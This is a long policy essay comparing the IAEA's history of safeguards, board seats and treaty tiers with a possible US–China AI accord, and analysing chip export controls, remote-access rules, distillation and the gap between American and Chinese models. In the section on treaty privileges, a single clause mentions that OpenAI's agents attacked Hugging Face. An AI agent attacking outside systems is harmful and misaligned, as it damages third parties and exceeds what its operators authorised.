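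In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, under which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency to distribute for peaceful use. His speech did not mention safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*. Moscow objected, fairly, that the plan would leave existing bombs alone and that new reactors would produce more plutonium. But it agreed to negotiate, and in 1956 it joined a group of 12 countries, including Czechoslovakia and India, that drafted the agency's founding treaty, the Statute. That October, 81 countries unanimously approved the Statute, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

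Under its Statute, the IAEA offers countries nuclear materials, equipment and training, and in return it may check that they do not use this help for any military purpose. Safeguards under the Statute cover only what the agency supplies or supervises and whatever else a government asks it to inspect. If the agency helps a country obtain a research reactor, for example, inspectors can visit that reactor but have no right under the Statute to visit a second one that the country builds by itself.

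Both superpowers could easily accept these terms. Neither needed the agency's help, so neither had to admit its inspectors, and both got a say in how it treated other countries. In *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich finds that American and Soviet negotiators sometimes understood each other strikingly well. Countries that produced uranium and countries that expected to receive help often opposed each other as rival blocs. Many poorer countries feared "atomic colonialism", in which a few governments would control a technology that everyone needed.

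Historians disagree about whether it made sense to offer nuclear help in return for inspection. A summary of Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) calls the agency's mission paradoxical, because spreading nuclear knowledge could help countries build the weapons inspectors were supposed to prevent. The introduction to RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 24*, a discussion of her book, argues that there was no paradox and that combining the two tasks was an obvious step towards global governance. Both views have merit, since the help gave countries a reason to let inspectors in but also trained people who could later work on bombs. An AI agency that offered advanced models in return for inspection would face the same problem.

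### Why Moscow and New Delhi opposed safeguards

At the 1956 conference on the Statute, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, argued that inspectors would visit only countries that needed help, so governments that already had bombs would escape inspection. He also opposed giving the agency control over the plutonium that a recipient's reactors produced. India planned to use plutonium as fuel in later reactors, and agency control would have given foreigners a say in its energy policy. In the end, a country could keep the plutonium it needed for peaceful use, but the agency could require it to deposit the rest.

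The Soviet Union sided with India, which won it goodwill in newly independent countries. It also did not yet see much use for the inspectors. In 1961 both governments opposed the agency's first safeguards rules, which applied only to small reactors. The same year Soviet diplomats tried to stop Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist, from becoming director general. They failed, but the Soviet Union stayed in the agency, and Eklund held the post for 20 years.

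By the middle of 1963 Moscow had changed course and supported extending safeguards to large reactors. Fischer writes that the two superpowers began looking for common ground in nuclear arms control after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while concern grew that more countries would build the bomb. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. They also had reason to regret supplying China with nuclear technology from the mid-1950s without agency inspections. They cut off this help in 1959 as relations soured, but when they changed course on safeguards they knew that China was working on a bomb, which it tested in October 1964.

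Safeguards now looked likely to restrain countries that Moscow feared, and still required nothing of the Soviet Union. Washington and Beijing could find a similar shared interest in AI controls that apply mainly to other countries and private groups. The Tribune warns that the talks the two governments agreed to in September 2026 could become an effort to set rules for everyone else.

### A Board with places for rivals

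Every IAEA member has a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Most of the power lies with the 35-seat Board of Governors, which has 13 designated members and 22 elected members.

The outgoing Board fills the designated seats, first choosing the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced member from any of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. Three regions currently gain a seat this way. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms and reserves 20 of those seats for particular regions, including five for Latin America and four for Africa. An elected member cannot immediately run again for the same kind of seat, but the Board can designate the same country every year.

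This formula has guaranteed places for the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia without naming any of them. It has also served non-aligned countries, those outside the two Cold War alliances. During the drafting, India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Mayhew notes that India was the first to propose eight regions and that its list came closest to the final one. India has regularly held a designated seat, although it never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has built nuclear weapons.

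The IAEA's Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto, unlike on the Basel Committee, where one country can hold up a standard. A rival government can therefore lose a Board vote and still keep its seat, as the Soviet Union did over Eklund.

An AI agency could use a similar formula to seat both the United States and China, but its members would have to agree on what "most advanced" means. In the 1990s an IAEA expert group largely agreed on the criteria for designated seats but not on how to weigh them. A country could lead in AI models but lag in chips, and the ranking could change within a year.

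The Board has also become less representative. In 1957 it had room for 23 of the agency's 60 members, or 38 per cent. By 2025 the agency had about 180 members, and the Board's 35 seats covered only 19 per cent of them. The General Conference approved an increase to 43 seats in 1999, but Mayhew found that only 68 of the required 120 members had accepted the change by 2025. Some countries cannot run for election because no regional group has admitted them. Kazakhstan said in 2021 that it had been trying to join one for 30 years.

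### The unequal obligations

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, greatly extended the agency's inspections. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members have to give up nuclear weapons and let the agency safeguard their peaceful nuclear activities, including those they developed without foreign help. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

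| Countries | What the agency can inspect | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| More than 180 NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use ("comprehensive safeguards") | Very little, though material for uses such as submarine fuel can leave normal safeguards |
| United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Civilian sites that each government offers, from which the agency selects some | Weapons programmes and any site the government withholds |
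| India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT | Particular sites, materials or equipment named in each agreement | Weapons programmes and all other sites |

The five nuclear powers' offers to accept inspections began as a concession to their allies. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries or expose commercial secrets while American competitors were exempt. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to open US civilian sites to the agency too, except those important to national security. Because its budget is limited, the agency inspects only a few of the sites offered, so these visits serve more as a sign of goodwill than as a check.

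### What inspectors try to detect

The agency's unit of measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, including what it would waste in the process. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Highly enriched uranium is uranium in which a plant has raised that share to 20 per cent or more.

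Iran's stock before the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025 shows how the measure works. The agency estimated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At the full 60 per cent, the stock would contain:

0.60 × 440.9 kg = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

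This is why news reports say that Iran had enough uranium for ten weapons, though it would have had to enrich the uranium further to use it in a typical weapon.

The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a set time. The goal is about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor. It is three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, because a country would first have to extract it, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

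Inspectors start with a nuclear site's accounts. They add the opening stock to arrivals, then subtract departures and the closing stock. Anything left over is "material unaccounted for", which can mean theft, diversion or imprecise measurement. At a plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would leave 80 kg in doubt, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and visits.

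An AI agency would need a comparable goal, such as detecting secret training runs above a certain size within a set time. It would have to keep lowering any threshold based on compute, whereas the IAEA's figures are fairly stable because they are based on nuclear physics.

### How China came in

In 1956 the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia wanted the organisers to invite the People's Republic of China to the conference on the agency's Statute, but the government in Taiwan took China's seat. The agency's Board recognised Beijing as China's only representative in December 1971, soon after the UN did, but Beijing did not join until 1984.

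Board members had been arguing for seven years about seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia, but in June 1984 they agreed on an extra designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to the Board's record, which Mayhew quotes. The amendment adding the seat did not take effect until 1990, but China has held its seat since 1984.

The agency still applies safeguards in Taiwan, including inspections, although Taiwan was removed as a member. An AI agency that monitored chip production would need a similar arrangement to cover TSMC's factories there, since Beijing would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a state.

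China resisted the NPT even longer. Because it had tested a weapon in 1964, it could have joined from the start as a nuclear-weapon state and kept its arsenal, but for years it denounced the treaty as a superpower scheme to keep a nuclear monopoly. It joined in March 1992, after France, the other holdout among the five nuclear-weapon states, had announced that it would. By then China was importing nuclear power technology and trying to recover from its isolation after 1989. Its offer of civilian sites for inspection had already taken effect in 1989.

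Joining the agency did not immediately change China's export policy. A Chinese state company later sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium at a site without safeguards, and in May 1996 China promised the United States that it would not help such sites. American pressure seems to have mattered at least as much as China's treaty obligations. An AI accord that included China might likewise need years of further bargaining before Chinese exporters complied.

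### A club of suppliers beside the agency

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, exposed a gap in the system. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water (which the reactor needed to run) from the United States. Both countries had asked for a promise of peaceful use, and India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The agency had no safeguards on the reactor, and India had not joined the NPT, so it had broken no treaty.

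The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on conditions for their nuclear exports. They did not give importing countries a vote. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group, by then much larger, decided that importers without recognised nuclear-weapon status should generally accept comprehensive safeguards before buying reactors or fuel. China joined the group in 2004.

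A closed club of nuclear suppliers formed alongside the inclusive IAEA without destroying it. But the club included both superpowers, and Moscow had as much interest as Washington in keeping the technology from new countries. Today's chip controls are aimed mainly at China, one of the two leading AI powers. The nuclear precedent would fit better if American and Chinese suppliers jointly refused to sell the most dangerous AI technology to buyers that would not accept inspections.

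The Nuclear Suppliers Group made its biggest exception for India in September 2008. The United States wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China, and pressed the other members to allow nuclear trade with it. China had doubts but did not block the decision, which needed consensus. India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes, placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and repeated its pledge not to test. It kept its weapons and could now buy foreign reactors and fuel without joining the NPT.

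Pakistan wanted the same waiver as India but did not get one, though China kept building reactors there. Since 2016 China has opposed India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arguing that India has not joined the NPT. India's waiver gave governments good reason to doubt that suppliers would apply their rules equally to friends and rivals. It also showed that a country could refuse for decades to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and still get many of the benefits. A Chinese negotiator would surely raise both points if Washington promised chips in return for good behaviour.

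### North Korea's withdrawal

The agency has caught violations that it could not then stop. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a weapons programme at sites it had never declared. The agency had mostly checked material that governments told it about. In 1997 it introduced an additional protocol that requires countries to provide more information and access to more places, but each government can choose whether to sign.

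North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors analysed samples and found signs that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden nuclear waste, and the government refused.

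The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it says extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it left the IAEA but accepted monitoring of a freeze on its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that its 1993 withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect. It exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006.

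The inspectors had found the false declaration within months of their first visits. Enforcement then depended on the UN Security Council, where China was reluctant to put heavy pressure on its neighbour, and the Council did not impose sanctions until 2006. If a country could leave an AI accord with a similar exit clause and start a large training run within weeks, other members would have much less time to respond.

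### Iran and the agency in late 2026

Iran is one of the NPT members that must accept comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA's Board first reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions, but they returned in 2025 after talks with the United States failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

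On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament had passed. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the law cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

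On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. China, Russia and Niger voted against. China and Russia joined Iran in rejecting the legality of the vote, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. China has little power over the Board's findings, but it can veto new sanctions in the Security Council, as can Russia. The United States has the same veto and would probably use it to protect a friendly state.

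Inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed sites at the end of November. They had visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September, but they did not know what had become of the enriched uranium. In its report of 13 November, the agency concluded that it could not rule out diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency suggested that Iran readmit inspectors gradually. Two days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the agency wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports.

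At the Board's meeting on 19 November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

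Iran's complaint has some merit, though it does not explain the uranium traces, which predate the war. Mint reports that the 2026 war also started a day after the agency reported activity near bombed sites. The timing does not prove that either report caused an attack, since governments plan such operations well in advance. But a country deciding whether to declare its sites will notice what happened to the ones Iran declared. Under an AI accord, China would have to consider whether disclosing the location and layout of its largest data centres could help someone sabotage them, and the United States would have the same worry about its own.

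### Who would accept the lesser status in AI

Most countries had good reasons to accept the lesser status of a state without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They had no realistic prospect of a bomb or trusted an ally to protect them, and they wanted their neighbours to give up weapons too. Even so, West Germany ratified the treaty only in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

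A country without a frontier AI developer might make the same choice if it received access to models and a voice in setting the rules. But it could have to give up more than countries that renounced nuclear weapons did. Germany and Japan gave up bombs and still built large nuclear power industries. With AI, the model that finds weaknesses in computer networks may also be the one that companies want for writing software, so a ceiling that applied only to the lower class would limit what its companies could sell. France, Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have AI ambitions and would resist such a ceiling. India's nuclear policy suggests that it would too. The Tribune notes that India has consistently argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capabilities.

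Deciding which countries qualify for privileges under an AI treaty would also be difficult. A nuclear explosion is a clear event, and the treaty's cut-off date had already passed when governments negotiated it. If an AI treaty gave privileges to countries that had trained a sufficiently capable model by a certain date, every government close to the threshold would have a reason to hurry.

China has joined security treaties both with and without special privileges. It accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no privileged class, and it waited more than 20 years to take its guaranteed place in the upper class of the NPT. But it is hard to find a security treaty in which China accepted fewer rights than the United States. China would probably consider an AI agency that treated the two countries as equals, whether both were privileged or neither was, and would almost certainly reject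 one that put it in a lower class. The United States would surely reject a lower status too.

Putting both the United States and China in the upper class would be easiest to negotiate but would defeat much of the purpose. Inspectors could examine a small laboratory in Kenya or Finland but would have no right to enter OpenAI or Moonshot, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals through separate treaties from 1972 onwards, not through the IAEA, and in 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites. Washington accepted Soviet inspectors because American inspectors got the same access. Neither Washington nor Beijing has tested whether the other would agree to such an exchange on AI.

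## What denying chips and models does to the technology on each side

Unlike the nuclear suppliers' rules, American controls on AI technology target the other leading power, and China is large enough to try to build what it cannot buy. This could produce separate technology systems. When a government denies access to a product, the excluded country pays for a substitute, which is usually worse at first. Its programmers then write software for the substitute, and once enough of them have, switching back to the original would also be expensive. By then the first government has little left to withhold. It also sees less of its rival's work, which now runs on machines that its own companies neither made nor operate.

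### CoCom and Soviet computers

The longest test of such a policy was CoCom, the Western export control committee, which began work in Paris in January 1950 and dissolved in 1994. Its members, eventually 17 countries including Japan and most of NATO, had no treaty but kept shared lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. The industrial list caused the most trouble because it covered machine tools, telephone equipment and computers that ordinary factories also wanted. From 1952 China faced a longer list than the Soviet Union did, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade.

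Allies found several ways around the rules. Many sales went through legally as exceptions, and in the late 1970s the United States asked for more of these than any other member. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to deliver anyway, and he backed down within five months. Other sellers broke the law. The Norwegian company Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba supplied machine tools and controllers that the Soviet navy could use to make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became a scandal in 1987.

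Soviet engineers had built respectable computers of their own by the mid-1960s. But at the end of that decade the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, partly to use the large stock of software written for it. The first copies appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original and two years after it announced the successor. East Germany later spent about 14 billion marks on microelectronics. By its planners' figures, one of its memory chips cost 534 marks to make when the world price was four or five West German marks.

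Scholars have found it hard to say how much of this lag CoCom caused. Seymour Goodman, an American specialist in Soviet computing, argued in the late 1970s that the Soviet Union learned a great deal from Western machines and publications but that its planned economy made poor use of what it learned. Factories had little reason to please customers, and maintenance was bad. The controls probably made Soviet computing slower and more expensive without being the main cause of its weakness. An American National Academies panel estimated that US controls also cost the country's own economy about $9.3 billion in 1985.

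In computing, the countries CoCom targeted copied the American system late and never built a real alternative. China is better placed to build one. Its chip and AI companies compete with each other, they have a huge home market, and developers around the world already use their open-weight models.

### Licensed chips that Beijing turned away

In January 2026 the United States partly reopened chip sales to China, for an older product, Nvidia's H200. Until then, officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that they would refuse a licence. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would judge each application on its merits if the chip stayed below limits on memory speed and "total processing performance".

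TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

This is under the limit of 21,000, which Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds at about 36,000. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not delay American orders, and they could ship to China at most half as many units as they shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export. The chips were subject to a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

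Few of the chips reached mainland China, mainly because of Beijing. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Demand was clearly strong. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

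On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue.

Washington was willing to sell the H200, but Beijing kept Chinese companies from buying it so that they would depend less on American technology. In the usual account, a country develops substitutes because its rival refuses to sell. Earlier refusals probably still mattered here, because Chinese officials had learned from three years of changing rules that American supply could stop at any time. An offer of chips may therefore be worth less to the Chinese government than to Chinese companies.

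### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them abroad. In January 2025 the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was among the largest cloud customers of the American company Oracle. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies.

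US law was unclear about Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send these chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. In May 2026 officials confirmed that this included Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). Renting out a chip's computing power seemed not to require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that such a service fell outside the export regulations because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

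BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not yet a total ban.

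The volume counts as significant above 12 million TPP, added up across every chip available to such customers in one data centre or in several linked ones. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out that 758 H200s would exceed it. A Chinese laboratory could still do useful experiments with 757. But suppose it wanted to train the hypothetical model described earlier, which needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice:

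757 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

(6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6.3 years

So the threshold permits research but makes frontier training impractical. Chinese companies can't avoid it by hiring a middleman, because the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the chip seller has grounds to presume that they include companies the rule restricts.

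The rule also affects countries it does not target. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient is an American company. BIS listed import restrictions among the penalties it would consider for countries that tolerate evasion. In 1982 Reagan had to retreat from a similar claim over European companies because they had the backing of governments that Washington needed as allies. The Southeast Asian governments have less power to resist, and they cannot turn to another supplier equal to Nvidia.

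The new control covers exports, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States, as National Law Review points out. This gap is deliberate or at least convenient. An American operator can see how many chips such a customer uses, and can disconnect it. Washington could not see the same work in a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The November rule gives up some of the information and leverage that come from renting out chips, in order to slow Chinese training.

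Even the US government seems to have been divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

### Access to finished models

American companies had shut China out of their best models before the US government acted. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its programming interface in July 2024. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu were offering free usage and help with moving to their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operated. The Chinese government has never let ChatGPT or Claude complete the registration that a public chatbot needs.

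Chinese customers therefore had little access to lose when Washington's June order against foreign users led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers in allied countries suffered most. Washington later reversed the order, and by the end of the year a successor, Fable 5.2, was the highest-ranked public model in the world.

The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June could make such access more dependable for the countries it included, but it would also make the division between countries more formal. Governments inside the scheme would have less reason to pay for their own models, and those outside would have more. If partners only had to accept common safety tests, they could still buy from China. If they had to remove Chinese models from their networks, the scheme would separate the two markets much faster than the chip controls have.

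Washington has dropped its one general rule on exporting models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule removed it from the regulations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government can still issue orders about particular models, as it did in June. Foreign customers are arguably worse off than they would be under a strict published rule, which would at least let them plan.

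### Distillation

A developer that cannot use a rival's model openly may still learn from its answers. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to predict the replies word by word. The student gains most when the teacher also shows its chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer, because the student can then imitate the method as well as the result.

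Distillation can be very cheap. A million replies of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 20 trillion in the hypothetical training run. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $50,000. Distillation cannot replace the rest of training, because a student model needs broad knowledge before it can learn from the teacher's replies. The student also rarely surpasses its teacher in the skills it copies.

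In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the company had a commercial interest in the accusation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

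American companies have responded by looking for suspicious patterns of use, closing accounts and hiding their models' chains of thought. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and they have reportedly begun to affect DeepSeek. But a model's written reasoning is one of the few clues outsiders have to why it did something dangerous, so hiding it from Chinese competitors also hides it from safety researchers in both China and the United States.

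### How far behind Chinese models are

People usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. If an American model first reached a certain test score in April and a Chinese one matched it in November, the Chinese lag was seven months. That figure describes past progress, and China could take five months or 12 to repeat the next seven months of American progress, depending on chips, ideas and money.

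Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had reported estimates that open models lagged closed ones by four to eight months. Tom's Hardware collected several later figures, including one from Mozilla and a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

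| Source | Result | What it compares | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average | The best Chinese and American models since 2023 | The effect of any 2026 control |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | 4 to 8 months | Open and closed models | The gap between countries, since some open models are American |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Open-weight models and the frontier | The same |
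| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | How either country's best model performs |
| Artificial Analysis, late 2026 | 47 points against 65 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | A lag in months |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Up to 9 months | The frontier and Chinese models if present trends continue | What has already happened, since it is a projection |

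Chinese models seem to have trailed American ones by about half a year for most of the period since 2023, and the lag may now be growing. The rise in the table from three months to nine during the autumn does not show that the gap grew that much, because the sources measured different things and Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. All of these figures also leave out unreleased models, and American companies are known to hold back some of their strongest.

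The best evidence that the controls are having an effect is a Reuters report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware also relays a Bloomberg finding that Asian data centres had spare capacity once Chinese customers became harder to serve. Zhipu's delay could have other causes, and the company has a reason to blame US controls rather than admit that a model was disappointing. But an idle data centre in Malaysia is hard to explain unless customers lost access.

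### Huawei's chips and the software around them

Nvidia's strongest protection against competitors is CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Nearly two decades of AI code was written for it. A laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt this code to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, then find out why calculations that worked before have become slow or wrong. DeepSeek is now making that move, Tom's Hardware reports. Because CANN is open-source and DeepSeek publishes much of its own code, each problem it solves could make the move easier for the next Chinese company.

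Chinese chips remain much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT should perform 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H200, which Washington considers old enough to sell to China, is about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion (based on its total processing performance, or TPP, of 15,832). Nvidia's new Rubin has at least 17 times the Ascend's peak speed, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. China can partly make up for this by linking more chips together, if it can manufacture enough of them and supply the electricity.

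Chinese companies would not switch from Nvidia to Huawei for performance alone. Suppose switching costs a company 100 upfront and 20 a year in lost efficiency, while a sudden loss of American supply would cost it 300. If the company puts the chance of a cutoff at 10 per cent a year, staying with Nvidia has an expected cost of 30 a year, so switching saves 10 a year and takes a decade to pay for itself. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected cost of staying is 150 a year, and switching pays for itself in less than a year. An unpredictable supplier can therefore drive customers away even while it is still selling to them. Nvidia's H200 chip went from forbidden to licensed to unavailable within a year, and the American and Chinese governments both contributed to those changes.

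The companies are still hedging. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that needs no special permission. The cards have a combined list price of over $35 billion, and spending on that scale suggests the companies don't expect to abandon the hardware soon. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use the few approved H200s for training and to favour Chinese chips for inference, the everyday running of finished models. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips, so the software may separate there first.

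American developers are also producing substitutes for Chinese technology. People who wanted a capable model to run on their own computers have mostly had to choose a Chinese one. Thinking Machines, an American company, has now released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. A bank or ministry that distrusts Chinese software can switch to it without losing much capability. If such users switch, Chinese developers will have fewer foreign users to learn from.

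### Whether the lead is worth the separation

Supporters of the controls say that they preserve the lead that lets American developers slow down safely, as in Amodei's case for pacing the frontier. Some evidence supports this. Chinese companies are paying three times as much for an old chip as they were a year ago, and Zhipu is behind schedule. The cost to American industry looks small for now. The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, but Kress said other customers were waiting for the same chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). CoCom's members seldom had other buyers waiting when they gave up a sale.

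Critics reply that the controls help fund a rival system. Huawei may win the sales that Nvidia cannot make in China, and its engineers learn from customers' complaints. Once Chinese developers no longer need American chips, Beijing would have one less reason to accept limits in exchange for them. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures in response to the November rule, which is at least consistent with this view. Still, the critics have to explain why Beijing held back purchases of the H200 when China could have bought it. If the Chinese government would build its own system anyway, relaxing the controls would speed up Chinese AI without preserving much of American chipmakers' position in China.

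Controls have sometimes been useful in bargaining. In September 2025 the United States expanded its restrictions on blacklisted companies to cover the firms they own. It suspended the expansion two months later as part of a trade truce, in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the pause until 10 January 2027. So Beijing will bargain to escape American controls, but it offered access to minerals in this case, and nobody has yet seen it offer a limit on AI.

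The next year should help show which side is closer to the truth, and the first test is the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Beijing lets them in now that renting abroad has become harder, its companies' needs still outweigh its wish for independence, and Washington can still use access to chips in a negotiation. If Beijing leaves them in storage while Chinese laboratories postpone their models, Washington has much less to offer than it thinks.

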